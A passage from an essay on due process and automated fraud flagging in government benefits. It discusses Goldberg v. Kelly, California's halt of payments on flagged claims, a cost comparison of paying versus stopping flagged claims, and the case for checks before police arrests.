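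In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court established a right to a hearing before the government cuts off a person's welfare benefits. Gilman considers such hearings vital but inadequate against errors on the scale that automated systems produce. Fifty years after that ruling, California stopped payments on its flagged claims without notice.

Continuing to pay flagged claims costs money. Suppose an agency flags 100 claims worth $300 a week each and needs four weeks to check them. If 45 are fraudulent, the highest share consistent with the California investigation, paying every claim sends $54,000 to criminals, while stopping every payment withholds $66,000 from honest people. The agency can pay honest people later but may never recover money from a criminal gang. That is a good reason to stop payments when, for example, hundreds of claims share one bank account. It doesn't justify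 stopping every flagged payment, because honest claimants could lose their homes while they wait.

Nobody can give back time in jail, so police should make checks like the one that cleared Lipps before they arrest someone, even if the real culprit stays free a few days longer.
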